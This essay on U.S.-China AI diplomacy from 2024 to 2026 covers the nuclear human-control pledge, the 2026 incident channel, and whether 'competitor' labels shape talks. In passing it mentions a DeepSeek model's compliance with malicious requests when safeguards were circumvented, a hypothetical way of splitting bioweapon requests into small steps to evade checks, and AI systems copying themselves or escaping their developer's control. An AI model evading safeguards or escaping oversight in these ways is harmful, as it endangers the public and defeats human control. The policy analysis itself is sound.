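Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* compares the two governments' accounts of the meeting. The Americans called it "candid and constructive" and said keeping channels open was part of "responsibly managing competition". The Chinese called it "in-depth, professional, and constructive". The Americans complained about the misuse of AI, including by China, while the Chinese complained about American chip restrictions. The two governments produced no joint statement, project or rules. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes the results as "modest".

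The two governments sent different kinds of officials. The White House's National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, which included specialists in AI safety. The head of the Chinese delegation came from the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, which handles overall relations with Washington. Geopolitechs infers that Beijing saw the talks mainly as a way to steady the relationship, like the earlier climate talks, while Washington wanted a narrower channel for managing risk. China's AI talks with Britain in May 2025 support this inference, because the head of the foreign ministry's arms control department chaired them, according to China's Foreign Ministry (2025).

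If that reading is right, labels may matter more to one side than to the other. A government that treats AI talks as a sign of good relations has a reason to stop them when relations worsen, while one that treats them as a safety measure has a reason to continue.

### The nuclear statement and the gap in 2025

In July 2024 Beijing suspended separate talks on nuclear arms control, citing American arms sales to Taiwan. Four months later, at their last meeting in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Geopolitechs, this was the first time the two countries' leaders had formally agreed to keep AI from making that decision.

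In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Washington conceded little, because it had already made the same promise alongside Britain and France in 2022. Neither government can verify that the other is keeping the promise, because neither can inspect the other's command systems. But the promise is short and both governments published it, so officials in either capital can quote it. It remains the most specific commitment on AI that the two leaders put in writing, and they made it while Washington still officially called the relationship "competition".

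The two governments had also agreed to hold a second round of AI talks, but Biden left office before it took place. Donald Trump's officials showed little interest. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice-President JD Vance warned other governments that working with authoritarian states on technology meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". On 23 July the White House published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, which aimed in part to counter Chinese influence in the international bodies that set rules for AI. Three days later China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a new world organisation for cooperation on AI.

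This period best fits the view that hostile language closes off talks. Washington described AI as a race against China and held no AI safety talks with it. But the two governments were also fighting a trade war for much of the year, and Geopolitechs notes that their negotiations on AI concerned chips and computing power. The gap in safety talks also did not closely follow changes in official language. It began in January 2025, before the new administration had published any strategy, and lasted for five months after the White House dropped "strategic competitor" that December. Trump spoke warmly of Xi throughout.

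### The agreement to start again

Relations between the United States and China were tense in the weeks before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) lists American sanctions on Chinese satellite firms and oil refineries, charges that a California mayor acted as a Chinese agent, and a memo on AI. In the memo, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal advanced AI from American companies. Official American language about China was therefore getting harsher on AI, the subject of the coming talks.

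Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, told CNBC during the summit that "the two AI superpowers are going to start talking". He wanted a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, such as terrorists and criminal gangs. Trump was less keen, telling Fox News that guardrails were possible but "a little hard" to agree on "when we are competing with each other".

China's foreign ministry announced the agreement on 19 May in a statement reproduced in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House had not formally announced it by then. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the agreement a significant but little-noticed outcome. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* reports that specialists were unsure how promising the new channels were.

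Trump's remark is the most direct evidence in these talks that thinking of China as a competitor limits what a president will agree to. But it is evidence about the effect of the competition itself more than the effect of the label. Earlier in the same interview, Trump said that America was leading by a lot and was going to win, so he would presumably have worried about guardrails even if his officials had called China a partner.

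### One dialogue with two names

In July, Quartz (2026) reported plans for talks in September led by Bessent, who was also Trump's chief trade negotiator with China. The first session took place shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington. China's commerce ministry said the session was held "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The ministry counted only sessions held since that mechanism began, which left out the earlier talks in Geneva.

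The two presidents still held different positions on AI when they met. On 24 September Trump posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", while Xi said that both countries could and should ensure that it stayed under human control (The Business Times, *'Under human control'*, 2026). Within two days their governments had published lists of what they had agreed. The table compares the passages on AI, using the American text quoted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) and the Chinese text from Xinhua.

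| Subject | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | Exchanging views on the risks and benefits of SI | Exchanging views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next meeting | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| What to call the technology | Both sides agreed on "super intelligence" | No such agreement |

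Trump prefers to call all AI "super intelligence," a term researchers usually reserve for systems that would outperform people at nearly everything. The Chinese text uses "AI" throughout, so if Beijing did accept the American term, it did not do so in its own document.

The two names are for a technology and not a rival, so readers can infer little about hostility from them. The difference shows that the governments could set up a dialogue without agreeing on what to call its subject, much as they could sign the Shanghai Communiqué in 1972 without agreeing on Vietnam. It could still cause trouble in an emergency. If criminals used an ordinary Chinese coding model to shut down an American hospital's records system, an official in Beijing would recognise an AI incident, but an official who took "super intelligence" literally might not think the channel covered it.

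The larger problem is that neither government has defined an incident under either name. Washington had proposed an alert system for incidents that threaten national security, Stan reports, but the American fact sheet doesn't set a threshold. Berkowitz (2026) writes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that some people have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", but that nobody has explained what each side would have to tell the other. The comparison makes the new channel sound more developed than it is, since the 1963 agreement specified the cables, equipment and routes.

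Kratsios immediately set limits on the dialogue, writing that Washington was committed to it but would not let it "drift toward global governance". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that some experts saw no major breakthrough in the summit but thought working groups could keep problems from escalating.

### What the leaders said in Shenzhen

On 10 November, in prepared remarks to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York, Bessent said that the two countries should have no illusions about their differences over AI. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and said that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a Russian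 state report, described the speech as the launch of the dialogue, although Beijing dates the first session to two months earlier. A week after the speech, public statements still did not specify who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

On Monday 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips. The new rules also covered chips in foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. That same week, the United States promised to manage AI's dangers with China.

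In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump said the two leaders had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but he gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) gives the phrase as "minimum guardrails" and adds that Trump and Xi had discussed superintelligence without defining it. Trump also said he opposed global rules that could hold the technology back, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Beijing's account mentioned keeping AI under human control, a point Xi had already made in September.

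The next day, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". In the same sentence he said that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and later he spoke of any "major military operation". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports these remarks. A drone that picks out and attacks a single truck without human approval would break a rule about any military decision, but probably not a rule about major operations.

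Voice of America reported that the agreement appeared in no written statement released after the talks, so anyone outside them who wants to know what Xi promised in Shenzhen has to rely on a television interview with the American treasury secretary. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. The 2024 Lima statement is much narrower, covering only nuclear weapons, but both governments published it.

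Bessent also said that the agreement had "nothing to do with competition", and that American companies should keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using. Six months earlier, Trump had cited competition as a reason to hesitate over guardrails. Bessent, his treasury secretary, separated the two issues but spoke more harshly about Chinese AI than Trump had.

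### Which cause fits the dates

The 2024 talks in Geneva took place under the label "strategic competition", so labels alone do not decide whether the two countries talk. A weaker claim, that softer language allows more cooperation, fits better. The 2026 arrangements, made under friendlier language, are more ambitious, since Geneva was a single meeting and the new dialogue is meant to continue and includes an incident channel. Fudan University also argues that the narrative of "strategic competition" had increasingly shaped how the two countries discussed AI.

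Three other things changed as well, and they can be compared by date.

| Possible cause | When it began | AI talks agreed soon afterwards? |
|---|---|---|
| Trade truce | October 2025, in Busan | No; the agreement came more than six months later |
| Softer American strategy | December 2025 | No; the agreement came five months later |
| Alarm at AI's abilities in cyberattacks | April 2026 | Yes, the next month |
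| Regular summits | May 2026 | Yes, at the first of them |

The alarm followed the release of Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic with unprecedented abilities in cyberattacks. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that the release heightened concern among senior officials in both countries. Bessent linked the talks to Mythos in the interview in which he announced them, mentioning its jump in ability and predicting similar jumps from OpenAI and Google. As Schelling's theory would predict, the two governments were more willing to talk once they shared a danger.

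The alarm only partly explains the talks. China's Foreign Ministry attributed the improvement in relations to the leaders' meetings, phone calls and letters, and nearly every official step on AI since 2023 has come at a summit, where both governments want results to announce. The trade truce explains who ran the talks. Bessent and the Chinese officials who negotiate tariffs also led the AI session in September, which gave the AI dialogue a venue and a schedule it would otherwise have lacked.

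The truce and the softer strategy probably both helped, since it is hard to imagine Trump visiting Beijing in the middle of the 2025 tariff war. But neither was enough, because the truce had been in place for half a year, and the Busan summit had passed, before the governments agreed to talk about AI. Of the possible causes listed, only the alarm in April was both new and about AI. However, the May summit was also the first after the softer strategy, so the dates don't rule out that the wording helped.

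The truce's expiry on 10 January 2027 offers a further test. If the two governments let the truce lapse but keep their friendly description of the relationship, it should become clearer whether the AI dialogue depends on that description or on the trade talks in which it takes place. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, quotes Trump telling Xi that "we are never going to have a problem" as long as the two of them are in charge. This suggests another weakness, because the relationship may depend on the two leaders, and Trump's term ends in January 2029.

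### The language of a race

In official AI policy, the word "race" serves some of the same purposes as "adversary" does elsewhere. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University argued that talk of a race can do harm even if nobody is racing, because it may lead governments and companies to start. A real race, they wrote, would encourage developers to neglect safety and could make conflict more likely. They wanted researchers to describe AI as a shared opportunity instead. In 2025, Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that there was little evidence that China's leaders were racing to build AI superior to humans.

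Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman showed in *Racing to the precipice* (2013) how hostility could affect safety. In their model, several teams compete to build a powerful AI, and a team that skimps on safety is more likely to finish first but also more likely to cause a disaster. Each team's enmity, e, ranges from 0, for a team that doesn't mind a rival winning, to 1, for a team that thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

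A simplified version shows the effect. If Arland's developers test their system fully, they have a 50 percent chance of beating Borland and no risk of disaster. If they test less, their chance of winning rises to 80 percent, but one in five of those wins ends in disaster. Borland's system is safe. A safe win is worth 1 to Arland, a disaster 0, and a win for Borland 1 − e. The value of each choice is

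full testing: 0.5 + 0.5(1 − e) = 1 − 0.5e

less testing: 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2(1 − e) = 0.84 − 0.2e

Arland does better with full testing when e is below about 0.53, and with less testing when e is above that. If years of calling Borland an enemy raised e from 0.4 to 0.6 among the people running the project, the label would have made the world less safe even though Borland had not changed. The link between words and enmity is an assumption of the model, as the link with grievances was in the Richardson example. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh argue for the link but don't measure it.

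### How agencies and companies describe Chinese AI

Lower-ranking officials have used harsher words than the two presidents. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented a September 2025 study of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI". The study, by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, found that one DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models. It also found that the DeepSeek models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives about four times as often as the American ones.

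The findings about safeguards would be useful to any government, including China's, because criminals can use a badly protected model as easily in China as in the United States. An American tester might have given the findings privately to DeepSeek's engineers in a safety dialogue. Lutnick instead used them to argue for buying American products. The "adversary" label did not produce the test results, but it turned the safety report into a sales argument, which Chinese officials had little reason to take in good faith.

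Companies have a commercial interest in the same language. In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that the Chinese state subsidised and controlled DeepSeek. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, was more careful in an essay that January. He wrote that he did not see DeepSeek's staff "as adversaries", but that they answered to an authoritarian government and that Washington should restrict their access to chips. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of "industrial-scale" campaigns to copy the abilities of its models, and Kratsios repeated the phrase in his memo two months later.

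In June, People's Daily Online's *AI for good* (2026) complained that American institutions, companies and politicians were trying to "smear" Chinese AI and putting up barriers to cooperation, even though the two presidents had agreed to talk. The complaint is evidence that Beijing notices such language, but Chinese officials still came to the September session.

The clearest sign of an enemy image came that month, when each government suspected that warnings about AI were a trick to help the other. A researcher resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives, and several company heads then called for tighter regulation. Amodei argued that such regulation would require cooperation between the United States and China, but also warned that China must not become the dominant AI power. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports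 that Trump dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity as a "sick conspiracy" to help China, while China's leaders and state-backed media called Amodei's warnings "fearmongering" meant to help the United States. The suspicion did not last long enough to stop the agreement later that month, and the rhetoric had cooled by then.

### Safety institutes and scientists

The United States has mostly worked on AI testing with friendly governments. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government testing bodies, first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. China has never joined. In late 2025 the group dropped "safety" from its name, and it now describes its work as measurement and evaluation.

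Distrust is an obvious explanation for China's absence from the network. A practical one is that China had no national institute to send until February 2025, when it presented the China AI Safety and Development Association, a group of existing laboratories and universities. Members of the network also discuss how to test unreleased models, which a government might not want to do with a rival, whatever label it used for that rival.

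Most of the members had signed the founding statement in Seoul on 21 May 2024, one week after the Geneva talks. The Biden administration was setting up one forum with friendly countries and another with China in the same month, and less happened in the one with China. Calling China a competitor seems to have affected which forum its officials joined more than whether anyone met them.

Unofficial meetings have been steadier than official talks. American, Chinese and other scientists founded the International Dialogues on AI Safety in 2023. At their Beijing meeting in March 2024, participants including the prominent computer scientists Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Andrew Yao of China proposed red lines for AI systems, including a ban on copying or improving themselves without human approval. The group met again in Shanghai in July 2025, during the gap in official talks and in the same week that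 the White House published *Winning the Race*.

Other groups also continued their talks. The National Committee on US-China Relations (NCUSCR) helped run a dialogue on the digital economy in Beijing in October 2025, which ended the day Trump and Xi met in Busan. In their consensus document, both delegations agreed that AI posed risks no country could handle alone (NCUSCR, 2025). In August 2026 Chinese officials, think tanks and American participants, including the Asia Society, discussed AI at a "track 1.5" meeting, in which only some participants are officials (MLex, *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation*, 2026).

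These meetings cannot commit a government, but officials can draw on them when official talks resume. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, which takes part in such dialogues, has warned that where two powers deeply distrust each other, either could mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for deliberate escalation. The channel that the two governments agreed on in September is meant to prevent that kind of mistake. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026), the centre's deputy director, found it remarkable that the two countries had gone more than two years without official AI talks. She argues that practical cooperation should exist alongside competition, so she does not ask Washington to stop using that word before the two countries cooperate.

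### Whether a label has blocked or opened contact

In 2023 Britain invited China to the first global summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park. Liz Truss, a former prime minister, asked the government to withdraw the invitation, arguing that Beijing saw AI as a tool of state control. The government refused. China attended and signed the summit's declaration alongside the United States, but it did not join the most practical part of the summit, an agreement among a smaller group of states to test new models before release.

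That year staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere also met Chinese AI experts in Geneva. Both governments knew about the meetings, but the participants kept them quiet until the Financial Times reported them in January 2024. This suggests that they expected criticism at home. If so, the hostile climate led them to meet privately but did not stop them from meeting.

The effects of legal listings are better documented than those of the words officials use. In May 2019 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a global professional body, barred Huawei staff from reviewing papers for its journals because the Commerce Department had put the company on its export blacklist. Chinese scientists protested, and the institute lifted the ban within days, after the department confirmed that peer review was allowed. Cautious lawyers had forbidden a legal activity because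 of the blacklist. The department had listed Huawei for specific conduct, without describing China as an adversary.

*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, a paper by Godek and Elmgren for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommends that an AI dialogue learn from the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement. Under this 1998 agreement, American and Chinese officers meet to discuss safety at sea and in the air. The paper concludes that such forums last when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides benefit. The officers kept meeting after the Pentagon called China a strategic competitor in 2018. Beijing cancelled the meetings in August 2022 because Nancy Pelosi had visited Taiwan, and resumed them in April 2024, when Washington was still calling China a competitor.

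There is less evidence that a soft label helped bring about AI talks. Beijing listed the AI dialogue among the results of a visit whose first agreed point was "constructive strategic stability". This fits Ma's point that Beijing wants a framework first. But China had agreed to the Geneva talks without any such phrase, and the phrase has not settled practical matters such as who answers the incident channel. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that leaders' support alone produces "a channel rather than a process", and that a process needs agencies that can test models, agree on thresholds and make sure somebody acts.

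### Whether the talks help Beijing

American hawks suspect that China wants the talks in order to stall. Pottinger and Gallagher listed the first AI dialogue among the poor results of Biden's diplomacy. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) similarly judges that Beijing's aims for the May 2026 summit as a whole were to prolong the trade truce, head off new tariffs and export controls, and gain time. The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) concludes that strategic competition "remains unchanged" and that Washington should use further meetings to test China's commitments.

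Washington tightened its chip controls three days before Shenzhen, and Xi met Trump anyway. This weakens the argument that the AI dialogue leads Washington to delay restrictions, since the talks did not delay the most important one that week. China's delegates had raised the controls in Geneva, and Domino Theory's *How chip export controls might factor into the U.S.-China AI safety dialogue* considers how they might come up in the new talks. One case can't settle the matter, because officials may have dropped other measures without telling anyone.

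The worry about information is harder to answer. When two governments compare how they test a model before release, each learns what the other can and can't detect. Suppose American testers explained that their checks for help with biological weapons miss requests that are split into many small steps. A Chinese laboratory could use this to repair its own model, and a Chinese intelligence officer could use it to get round the safeguards on an American one. *Racing to the precipice* also finds that, in its model, teams that know more about each other's progress take greater risks, because a team that learns it is just behind has more reason to cut corners.

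Former American officials reply that information flows both ways. Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, told an Asia Society event in July 2026 that talks give Washington "visibility into where China is going". Chow reports that she asked whether Americans wanted to cut themselves off from understanding China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit" them. Her argument assumes that Washington would learn more than it revealed. A Chinese official could make the same case in Beijing, and a Chinese delegate who read her remarks would have a reason to say little.

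The United States has had to decide before whether to share safety technology with China. American engineers built electronic locks in the 1960s to stop anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authority, and in the 1990s China asked for help with similar technology. The New York Times reported in 2007 that the Clinton administration had refused because it feared revealing too much about American weapons. The refusal came in the same decade that Clinton was working towards a "constructive strategic partnership" with China.

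Sharing a testing method is riskier than sharing an alert that a model has escaped its developer's control, because the method shows the other side how to hide the next failure, while the alert discloses only that something went wrong. Bessent has said he expects to exchange both. So far the two governments have agreed in writing only to exchange views and to set up the channel for incidents.
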